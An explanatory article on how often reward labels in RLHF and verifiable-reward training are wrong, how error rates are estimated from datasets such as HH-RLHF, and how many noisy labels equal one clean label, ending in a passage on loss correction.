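# Noisy Reward Labels: How Much Error Learning Tolerates, and Whether More Data Makes Up for It

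## Reward labels and the ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to push it towards answers that are helpful or correct. The scores may come from a person who says which of two answers is better, or from a program that compares the model's final answer with the one on an answer sheet. Each judgement is a reward label, and many reward labels are wrong. A rater may skim the answers, the answer sheet may have a misprint, or the program may mark 12/36 wrong because the sheet says 1/3. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, learns from whatever labels it is given, including the wrong ones.

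How much harm a labeling error does depends on the kind of error and on how the label reaches the policy, which is commonly by one of two routes.

### Comparing two answers

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. The policy writes answer A, which explains how air scatters light, and answer B, which claims that the sky reflects the sea. A rater picks A. Developers collect thousands of such choices and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. They then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five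 seconds to choose. When the policy is a language model, the rater can be another language model. Zhong, Shen and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), report that this practice is growing, mainly because human raters are expensive.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

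P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

Bradley–Terry therefore allows for raters who contradict themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths. But in this model the inconsistency depends only on the gap in scores, and it fades towards zero as the gap widens. The model doesn't account for a rater who picks the sea answer because a finger slipped. To allow for such errors, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people go on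 making errors however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers pick the better clip by luck, so the allowance amounts to a flip rate of 5%, where the flip rate (η) is the probability that a two-valued label is the opposite of the true one.

The allowance for labeling errors matters most when a label is clearly wrong. If a rater chooses the worse answer in a pair with a true gap of 5, plain Bradley–Terry gives that choice a probability of 0.7%, and the training penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, is 5.0. With the allowance, the probability is 5.6% and the penalty is 2.9, so one careless label changes the scores less. When developers make no allowance and 20% of labels flip at random, the gaps between scores shrink. With a true gap of 2, raters should choose the better answer 88% of the time, but the flips cut that to 73%, so the fitted gap is about 1, though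 the better answer still scores higher.

### Marking an answer right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the output. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on an openly documented reasoning model, describes a typical set-up with 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 coding tasks, where the task reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The developers gave no partial credit for passing only some of the unit tests (small programs that run the code on sample inputs), so that the policy could not gain reward by memorising the public ones.

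A mark of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the policy what to change. The most popular method for getting from the mark to the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same question several times. Each attempt is a rollout, and the method compares each rollout's reward with those of its neighbours:

advantage of rollout i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

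The constant δ is tiny and, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, only prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/3 and the policy produces eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If the checker rejects one of the correct rollouts because it ends in "12/36", that rollout's advantage drops to −0.38, and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. The other correct rollout's advantage rises to +2.65. If the checker instead accepts one of the six incorrect rollouts, all three rewarded rollouts, including the incorrect one, get +1.29. If all eight rollouts get the same reward,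 every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question in that round.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish reward errors caused by a wrong reference answer from those caused by a faulty comparison between the reference and the rollout. They regard faulty comparisons as engineering problems that developers can often fix. They consider wrong references the lasting bottleneck, because someone has to find and correct them one at a time.

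### Four kinds of error

The easiest error to analyse is the uniform random flip, in which every label has the same chance η of being reversed, regardless of what the two answers are like or which is better. A rater who occasionally presses the wrong key makes roughly this kind of error. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call a dataset with such flips "ε-mislabeled". Experimenters like the model because they can add the noise themselves at any rate they choose. At η = 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% they are wrong more often than right.

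Checkers tend to err more in one direction than the other, which calls for two numbers in place of one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that earn a reward, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that earn none. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give an example of each. Rule-based programs are strict and brittle, and reject 12/36 where the sheet has 1/3. Language models acting as judges are lenient in odd ways, and some accept a wrong answer because it opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates into Youden's index:

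J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect check has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a check with J below 0 rewards wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones. J is also the difference between the average reward of right outputs and the average reward of wrong ones. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, right outputs earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.6.

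The same two error rates can produce quite different shares of wrong labels, depending on how often the policy is right. If the policy in that example solves 20% of its problems, the checker mislabels 14% of rollouts, and only 64% of the rewarded ones are correct. If the policy solves 80%, the checker mislabels 26% of rollouts, but 97% of the rewarded ones are correct. The percentage of labels a checker gets wrong will therefore change as the policy changes during training, even if the checker stays the same.

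What counts as a false positive depends on what the label is for. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that the language model Claude found flawed reasoning behind about a quarter of the correct answers it read from a small mathematics model. A checker that looks only at the final answer rewards all of these, which is an error only if the developer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers.

Error rates can also vary from item to item. In the standard case they are higher for close calls, since raters often mix up two good answers but seldom mix up a good one and a terrible one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this by flipping labels often when the items are close and hardly ever when they are far apart. Im and Li do something similar by dividing the gap in true scores by a number ω before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. Setting ω = 1 gives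 Bradley–Terry itself. With ω = 2, raters who would have chosen correctly 88% of the time do so only 73% of the time. These errors are comparatively benign, since they fall mostly where a mistake matters little and the majority still favours the better answer on every pair.

Other errors that depend on the item are more harmful. A long proof with a subtle mistake in the middle may fool most readers, and then the flip rate on that item exceeds 50% even if the average over the dataset looks acceptable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the related criticism that correction methods mostly assume constant error rates, although complex or ambiguous prompts provoke more disagreement than simple ones. Cai and colleagues make this assumption in their own derivation but acknowledge that it fails when a phrase in the answer raises the chance of a false positive.

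Finally, raters can share an error. If most people mistake a confident tone for knowledge, ten raters comparing a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one will tend to choose the wrong one. Automatic checkers are the extreme case, because a fixed rule that rejects 12/36 once will reject it every time. Zhu and Kang object to experiments that flip labels at random because the checkers developers actually use for RLVR are typically deterministic, so random flips model them poorly.

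Telling shared errors from random ones requires labels from several raters on the same item. Imagine two datasets, each with 20% wrong labels. In the first, every rater has an independent 20% chance of error on each item, so a majority vote of three raters errs on about 10% of items, and a vote of eleven on about 1%. In the second, every rater mislabels the same 20% of items, so a majority vote errs on 20% however many raters vote. With only one label per item, the error rate is 20% in both datasets and can't be used to tell them apart.

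Errors described as "systematic" may not all push labels in the same direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies graded ratings, simulates a "systematic shift" by moving each label one grade up or down with equal probability, so the shifts largely cancel. The paper presents this as a model of raters who consistently apply the wrong thresholds, but if every rater were too generous, the labels would all shift upward.

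### Disagreement without error

A label can be wrong only if there is a true label, and some comparisons have none. If one rater wants a short answer about the sky and another wants a full one, they can choose differently without either making a mistake. This problem is worse for comparisons of style or tone than for mathematics, where a true answer exists even if the answer key doesn't have it. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, which identifies some of these cases but not pairs on which two raters firmly disagree.

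A Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish raters who waver from raters who disagree with each other. If 60% of choices go to A, the fitted reward gap is 0.4, whether every rater finds A very slightly better and wavers, or 60% of raters strongly want A and 40% strongly want B. In the first case, 40% of the labels are errors about a close call, while in the second none are errors and the gap reflects how the group is split. A flip rate makes sense only after someone has settled what the label should have been, using an expert, a proof, a careful second look or the majority of some named population.

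*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lists deliberate sabotage among the sources of noisy feedback. Sabotage differs from the other sources because an attacker can choose the labels that do the most damage.

### What "40% noise" means

Experimenters report noise as a percentage, and the same percentage can stand for very different amounts of damage. At least three usages are current.

| "40% noise" means | Right outputs earn a reward | Wrong outputs earn a reward | J |
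|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of labels flipped | 60% of the time | 40% of the time | 0.2 |
| 40% of labels replaced by coin tosses | 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.6 |
| 40% of questions given a wrong reference answer | always on the sound questions, never on the others | never on the sound questions; on the others, when they match the wrong reference | 1 on the sound questions; 0 or below on the others |

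Zhu and Kang attribute the first usage to Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, who by their account flipped up to 40% of reward signals at random. Christiano and colleagues use the coin-toss meaning for their 10% allowance, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies it to graded labels. When a label has two possible values, half of the random replacements are correct by chance, so 40% noise flips only 20% of the labels. With five grades, one replacement in five is correct by chance, so 40% noise changes 32% of the labels. At 100% noise, coin tosses destroy all the information in the labels, whereas flipping preserves it for anyone who knows the labels were flipped.

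Wrong reference answers differ from either, because the damage depends on what the policy writes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained on 800 mathematics questions and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the references. They call a wrong reference inactive if the policy never produces it. No rollout then earns a reward, so every advantage is zero and the question is wasted. They call a wrong reference active if the policy sometimes produces it, and GRPO then rewards that wrong answer.

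Suppose a policy solves a question 30% of the time. If the question has an inactive wrong reference, the checker mislabels 30% of the rollouts, all of them false negatives, and J for that question is 0. If the wrong reference instead matches a common mistake that the policy makes in 20% of its rollouts, the checker mislabels half of the rollouts and J is about −0.29, so training on that question alone would make the policy worse. The dataset's noise figure counts one bad question in either case.

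Any claim that a training method "tolerates 40% noise" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which labels were wrong and how. Anyone who trains on imperfect labels then faces two practical questions. The first is where the noise threshold lies, meaning the error rate at which learning from the labels stops improving the policy, however many labels there are. Rad and colleagues frame this as a choice between rate and fate, since noise may only slow learning or may change where the policy ends up. The second is whether, below that threshold, a developer can make up for wrong labels by collecting more labels or needs cleaner ones.

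## How often reward labels are wrong

Answering either question requires an estimate of the error rate, which developers can rarely get directly from their data. A preference dataset records which answer each rater chose, but not which answer was actually better. Researchers estimate the error rate in three ways. They can measure how often two raters agree about the same pair, but this misses any mistake that both make. They can compare the labels with judgments by experts or stronger models, but then any mistakes in those judgments are also counted as rater errors. In simulated tasks, they can compare the labels with the reward programmed into the simulator. That reward defines which answer is correct, but the comparison assumes that the raters were looking for the same thing as the programmer.

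Much of the published evidence concerns one dataset, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Its training set has 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies, and for each pair a rater chose the more helpful or more harmless reply.

### From agreement to error

Suppose two raters each choose the worse reply with probability e, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. With only two replies to choose from, the raters agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. The first happens with probability (1−e)² and the second with probability e², so their rate of agreement is

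A = (1−e)² + e²

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time will therefore agree on 82% of pairs. To go from agreement to error, expand the right-hand side to 1 − 2e + 2e². Doubling it and subtracting 1 leaves a perfect square, 2A − 1 = (1−2e)², and therefore

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters who labeled HH-RLHF. With A = 0.63, √(2A − 1) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51, so the estimated error rate e is about 24.5%, or roughly one wrong label in four.

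The calculation assumes that the researchers and the raters have the same error rate, but the researchers may err less often. If the two groups have different error rates e₁ and e₂, the formula becomes 2A − 1 = (1−2e₁)(1−2e₂). The raters' error rate would then be 37% if the researchers never erred, and 34% if the researchers erred 10% of the time.

| Agreement | Error rate if both sides err equally | Error rate if one side never errs |
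|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 20% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 30% |
| 63% | 24.5% | 37% |
| 56% | 32.7% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If 26% of pairs were so clear that nobody erred, and the other 74% so close that everybody guessed, two raters would agree on all the clear pairs and half of the rest. Their agreement would again be 63%, but 37% of the labels would be wrong. If both raters are equally good and do no worse than chance on any pair, 63% agreement is compatible with any error rate from 24.5% to 37%.

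All of this assumes that one reply in every pair is better. If neither reply is better in the 74% of pairs that are close, a dataset with no errors would also produce 63% agreement.

The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Raters who make the same mistakes agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, so the formula gives too low an error rate, and the shared errors can't be detected from agreement alone. In the extreme case, the raters are usually wrong together. An error rate of 75.5% also produces 63% agreement, and we can rule it out only by assuming that raters are right more than half the time.

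### Asking a stronger judge

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human labels in HH-RLHF against eight reward models chosen from the top of a public leaderboard. All eight models disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 18.7%. At least five of the eight therefore disagreed with the label on over a quarter of the dataset. The share was 39% for the harmlessness data and 21% for the helpfulness data.

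Some of these labels are plainly wrong. One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a reply suggesting that the user talk to the dog and let it explain what it needs. The rejected reply recommended a bed, a pillow and toys. Other cases are much less clear. In one, the user asked which breed of dog is the smallest. The assistant said in the first reply that it didn't really know, and in the second it asked whether the user had a specific type of dog in mind. Neither reply answered the question. The rater preferred the first, while most of the committee preferred the second.

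If the committee's majority were always right, the raters' error rate would be about 26%, close to the 24.5% from the agreement calculation. The match is weak evidence, because the committee also makes errors. If its majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the raters, the formula for unequal error rates gives the raters an error rate of about 20%. Independence is also doubtful, because developers often train reward models on the same public preference data, so the models may share preferences that the raters don't have.

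Yeh and colleagues then had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the committee. Unlike the original raters, these three could answer that both replies were good or both were bad. They often chose "both are bad" in the harmlessness data, where the original raters had to pick a winner. Among the pairs on which the whole committee and most of the new raters opposed the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mislabeling. Since the whole committee opposed the label on only 7.1% of the dataset, plain mistakes of this kind make up less than 5% of it. When the three new raters disagreed with one another, plain mistakes explained 2% of cases. The usual causes were different thresholds for what counts as good enough, different criteria, and questions about personal taste. The sample is small, but it suggests that the quarter of labels in dispute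 includes many forced choices and differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a higher estimate, that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. The figure comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for suspicious labels without an outside judge. Roughly, the tool trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags any label that contradicts a confident prediction. It flagged 48% of SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit comments, but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

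The gap between these two groups may reflect the format of the data more than the care of the raters. SHP and HH-RLHF record which of two answers won, while the other three datasets contain ratings of individual answers. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab evidently judged each reply on its own. But a good reply can still lose to a better one. Suppose that both replies in each pair are drawn at random from the same range of quality and that raters always choose the better one. A classifier that sees one reply at a time does best by predicting that replies in the better half win, and it will still contradict about 25% of the labels, even though all of them are correct. Cleanlab flags only confident contradictions, so it would not flag all of these, but 39% is probably too high as an error rate for the comparisons.

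The tool can also underestimate the error rate, because it learns what a normal label looks like from the labels themselves and can accept a systematic mistake as correct. Large errors can go unnoticed for months. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, once had a scoring bug, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

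### Comparing labels with a known reward

A simulator offers a way round the imperfect judge. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, looked at human judgements of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. People had compared short clips of the hand at work, and the simulator's own reward function could say which clip was better. The human choice contradicted the reward on 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. (For tasks with answer keys, experts can play the simulator's part by auditing the key, as they have for the database-query problems in BIRD, which feature in the later dispute over reasoning models.)

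An error rate of 60% is worse than guessing. Tired, careless or confused raters would push the error rate towards 50% but not past it, so carelessness alone can't explain 60%. Chance might explain it if the dataset is small, since pure guessing on 100 comparisons produces 60 or more errors about 3% of the time. The cause could also be a file that stores the choices in the wrong order, which would turn a 40% error rate into 60%.

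The raters may also have used a different standard from the simulator's. A simulator typically adds up reward at every step, so a clip that starts with the pen almost in position can score well even if the hand then does nothing useful. A person might prefer a clip in which the hand makes visible progress from a bad start. Both judgements are reasonable, so a disagreement is an error only if the developer wanted the simulator's judgement.

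Yang and colleagues take the figures as a sign of exceptionally noisy labels and argue that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance. Their own results cast doubt on this. Two of the three methods they tested on the two datasets still scored between 70 and 89 on the simulator's reward, while the third scored below 15. When they artificially flipped labels in a different task with a simulated four-legged robot, every method they tested performed worse as the flip rate neared 50%. If the pen labels were noisy in the same way, the two successful methods should have scored much lower.

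One explanation is that these methods didn't depend heavily on the labels. All three learned from a fixed set of recordings, and a policy that stays close to recordings of competent behaviour can do well even when its reward is wrong. Researchers call this the survival instinct, and Yang and colleagues chose different tasks for their main experiments to avoid it. On the pen tasks, they also gave their method an extra incentive to imitate the recordings. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good, though a 60% contradiction rate is also weak evidence that they were useless.

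### Whether raters stand by their own choices

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that raters hold the judgements their labels report. Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, tested this assumption with 50 participants recruited online. Each participant chose the better reply in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked the participant to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the other reply instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it as the better one.

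Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of theirs. Some defended the reply they had rejected. One participant had preferred an explanation that the name "morning star" refers to the planet Venus, but was then shown a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% is not an error rate, because the swap came after the choice and the original choice may have been sound. Participants also saw only one reply on the second page, with no letter or position to remind them which they had picked, and some may have noticed the change and kept quiet. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation even though they had not objected to a single swap. Other justifications drew on the reply the participant had originally chosen, as if they partly remembered it. The experiment does show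 that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch slips. Someone who clicks on the wrong reply and then sees it presented as their choice will usually explain why it is better.

Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If participants and original raters erred equally often, each group was wrong on about 33% of pairs. If the original labels have the 24.5% error rate implied by the 63% agreement, the participants' error rate was about 38%. If the comparison used all 1,000 choices, the sampling error on the 56.1% is about three points either way, so the shortfall from 63% is probably real. It might still be due to the choice of pairs, which Wu selected partly by length, rather than to worse raters.

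*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research, including work from 1964 in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have given one out of politeness. The paper argues that some reward labels arise in the same way, particularly on questions of value, but accepts that raters often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

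The researchers searched two datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 cases. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases, though some of those requests differed in meaning as well as wording. Among the pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

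These percentages can't be converted directly into a flip rate. If a rater gives one reply 70 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, a comparison with another reply changes only when the other reply scores between 50 and 70. The PluriHarms result is also based on only seven pairs of requests, rated by 100 people.

The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms did, however, give harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the average harm score rose and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing raters, but in the experiment they are the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

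The experiment doesn't establish which verdicts were right, so the 18.6% are not necessarily errors that filtering corrected. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close votes. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 will look very consistent because the scale leaves no room to vary, so filtering for consistency may favour strict raters whether or not they are more accurate. The paper leaves open whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better.

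A developer can at least measure inconsistency cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of their items a second time, after at least 20 others. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. When the labels are choices between two replies, the conversion from agreement to error also applies. A rater who repeats their own earlier choice 82% of the time has a random error rate of about 10%, if the errors on the two occasions are independent. But the test finds only errors that change from one occasion to the next. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed", when the developer meant "easy to act on", can repeat every choice and still mislabel many pairs.

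## How many noisy labels equal one clean label

A developer who has settled on a flip rate can work out what it costs in extra labels. Write a label as +1 if the rater picks answer A and −1 if the rater picks answer B, and let y be the label that a rater who never errs would give. With random flips, the recorded label equals y with probability 1−η and −y with probability η, so its average is

(1−η)·y + η·(−y) = (1−2η)·y

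At a flip rate of 25%, the noisy label still points the right way on average, but with half the strength.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer answers that include an example, and raters who never erred would choose the answer with the example in 60% of pairs. If each choice for the example counts as +1 and each choice against it as −1, the average label is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 labels, so 100 clean labels put the result two standard errors above zero, a common minimum for believing it. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the average drops to 0.1, but the standard error stays about the same. Keeping the result two standard errors above zero then requires a standard error of 0.05, which takes 400 labels.

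In general, the signal shrinks by 1−2η, while the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows by

noise factor = 1 / (1−2η)²

| Flip rate | Average noisy label when the true label is +1 | Noise factor | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
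| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | infinite | 0 |

For random flips, enough extra labels will make up for any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the factor becomes infinite, so no number of labels is enough. The same formula therefore gives both the noise threshold and the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label. Above 50% the average label changes sign, so more data makes the learner more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

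The noise factor can also be calculated from the agreement rate A between raters. When two equally good raters err independently, 2A − 1 = (1−2e)², as shown earlier, so the factor is 1/(2A − 1). The 63% agreement reported for HH-RLHF gives a factor of 3.8, which would make its 160,800 comparisons worth about 42,000 clean ones. If the true flip rate were instead 37% on every pair, the factor would be 15 and the dataset would be worth about 11,000 clean comparisons. The uncertainty about the error rate therefore leaves the dataset's effective size uncertain by a factor of about four.

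### Learning a rule from noisy labels

Averaging one quantity is easier than learning a rule that judges new answers. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that a sample larger by the same factor is enough for the harder task too. In their set-up a learner has a list of N candidate rules, each of which labels every possible item + or −, and one rule on the list is correct. Items arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and each correct label flips independently with probability η. The learner knows some upper bound η_b on the flip rate, with η ≤ η_b < 1/2. It draws

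m ≥ 2 / (ε²(1−2η_b)²) · ln(2N/δ)

labeled items and picks any rule that disagrees with as few of the labels as possible. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the chosen rule errs on no more than a share ε of new items from the same distribution.

The proof starts from how often a rule disagrees with noisy labels. A rule with true error rate d disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. The total is

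d(1−η) + (1−d)η = η + d(1−2η)

The correct rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η, and a rule with error ε disagrees more often by ε(1−2η). Noise shrinks the differences between the rules' disagreement rates but keeps the rules in order. Diochnos (2026) gives this as the reason picking the best-fitting rule still works, in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. The learner needs enough examples to detect a difference of ε(1−2η), and the square of that difference is the denominator in the theorem.

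Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers. The official wants to be right about at least 80% of travellers (ε = 0.2) and to be 98% sure that the training will achieve this (δ = 0.02). If the official has 1,000 candidate rules, the theorem requires 576 examples when η_b is 0, 2,303 when it is 25% and 14,392 when it is 40%. The last two numbers are about 4 and 25 times the first, matching the factors in the table.

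Because the number of labels required grows with the logarithm of N, lengthening the list of rules adds few labels, but a neural network amounts to an extremely long list. A reward model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that, for ε = 0.1 and a flip rate of 25%, the theorem would require about nine trillion labels. Developers manage with far fewer, so the theorem doesn't predict how many labels a network needs in practice. A large network can also memorise individual labels, including flipped ones, and then the rule with the fewest disagreements reproduces the errors. Finding the best rule can be hard even without a network, since Angluin and Laird showed that the search is NP-complete (no known method is fast on all large cases) for rules as simple as "these features must all be present".

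The assumption that every item has the same flip rate matters more for reward labels, and Angluin and Laird give a counterexample. Suppose there are two kinds of item, and the correct label for both is +. Raters mislabel the rare kind, which makes up 10% of items, 60% of the time and the common kind 48% of the time. The correct rule labels everything +, so it disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate and just under half. A rule that labels only the rare kind − disagrees with 47.2%, so with enough data the learner chooses the wrong rule.

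So error rates may vary between kinds of item, but the rate for each kind, not just the average, must stay below 50%. Diochnos shows that the best-fitting rule is no harder to learn when an adversary receives a random share η of the labels and chooses which of those to flip. But if the adversary can also replace the items, Angluin and Laird show that the best-fitting rule is reliable only if the adversary controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the examples, which is about 9% for a learner that must be right 90% of the time. They credit Kearns and Li with proving that no other method can do better.

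### When a clean label is worth more than the factor implies

The noise factor compares noisy labels with clean labels that the learner uses in the same way, by counting disagreements. If clean labels are perfectly predictable, the learner can instead discard a rule after a single mistake, because the correct rule never makes one. A rule with error ε has probability at most (1−ε)^m of making no mistakes on m clean examples, and from this Angluin and Laird derive that (1/ε)·ln(N/δ) examples are enough. For the customs official that is 55, whereas the noisy-label theorem requires 576 even when there is no noise. At a 25% flip rate the theorem requires 2,303, about 43 times as many as the learner needs with clean labels, although the table gives a factor of 4 because it compares with 576.

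Part of this gap arises because the proof gives a loose bound. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later reduced the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε. *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a bound for linear rules that also scales as 1/ε, and in which the flip rate appears only as 1/(1−2η), without the square. But that bound measures excess error against noisy labels, which is 1−2η times the error against true labels, so for a fixed true error the bound still scales as 1/(1−2η)².

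The rest of the gap is real. Suppose two rules differ on 1% of items. One clean label from that 1% shows which rule is right. If 25% of labels are flipped, a majority vote needs nine labels from the disputed items to be right 95% of the time, and nineteen to be right 99% of the time. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) proves that some penalty for noise is unavoidable for several common families of rules. Without noise, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the target error. With a flip rate that stays above some fixed level, it grows at least as fast as (1/ε)·log(1/ε). The logarithm doubles when the target error falls from 10% to 1%, so the penalty rises with the accuracy the developer wants.

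Marks in mathematics are of this predictable kind, since an answer is right or wrong, so the noise factor is the minimum number of noisy labels needed to match one clean one. Preference labels usually behave more like the simple calculation, because raters waver on close pairs even when nobody slips. Under Bradley–Terry, with 25% of labels flipped, estimating the score gap between two answers as precisely as one clean label allows takes 4 noisy labels if the answers are equally good, about 8 if the true gap is 2, and about 114 if it is 5. The figure of 114 is less of a problem than it sounds, because a developer seldom needs the exact size of a large gap, and even noisy labels soon show which answer is better.

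### Noise on top of noise

Experimenters who want to study label noise usually flip labels in an existing dataset, which already contains errors. A label ends up wrong if exactly one of the two processes reversed it, since two reversals cancel. If the rates are η₁ and η₂ and the flips are independent, the combined rate is η₁(1−η₂) + η₂(1−η₁), which rearranges to

1 − 2η_total = (1−2η₁)(1−2η₂)

If a dataset has 24.5% errors and another 30% of its labels are flipped at random, the signal is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204. The total flip rate is then about 40%, less than the 54.5% sum of the two rates. Noise factors also multiply, so 3.8 for the existing errors and 6.3 for the added flips give a total of 24. An experiment that reports good results "at 30% noise" on such data has therefore tolerated more than 30% noise, provided that the existing errors were random too.

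The same rule corrects test scores. If a reward model errs on 10% of pairs and 24.5% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, the signal is 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.408 and the model scores only about 70%. A perfect model would score 75.5%. Label errors at this rate therefore lower a model's measured accuracy and shrink the measured difference between two models by about half.

### Correcting the loss

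More labels make the noisy average more precise, but it stays smaller than it would be with clean labels. In the earlier example of a pair with a true gap of 2, flipping 20% of labels reduced the fitted gap to about 1, and it would still be about 1 with a million labels. The smaller gap does no harm if the developer only wants to know which answer is better. It can matter when training weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

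Natarajan and colleagues worked out a remedy for ordinary classification in 2013. It changes the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. For each recorded label, compute the usual loss for that label and the loss for its opposite, then combine them:

corrected loss = [(1−η) · loss(recorded label) − η · loss(opposite label)] / (1−2η)

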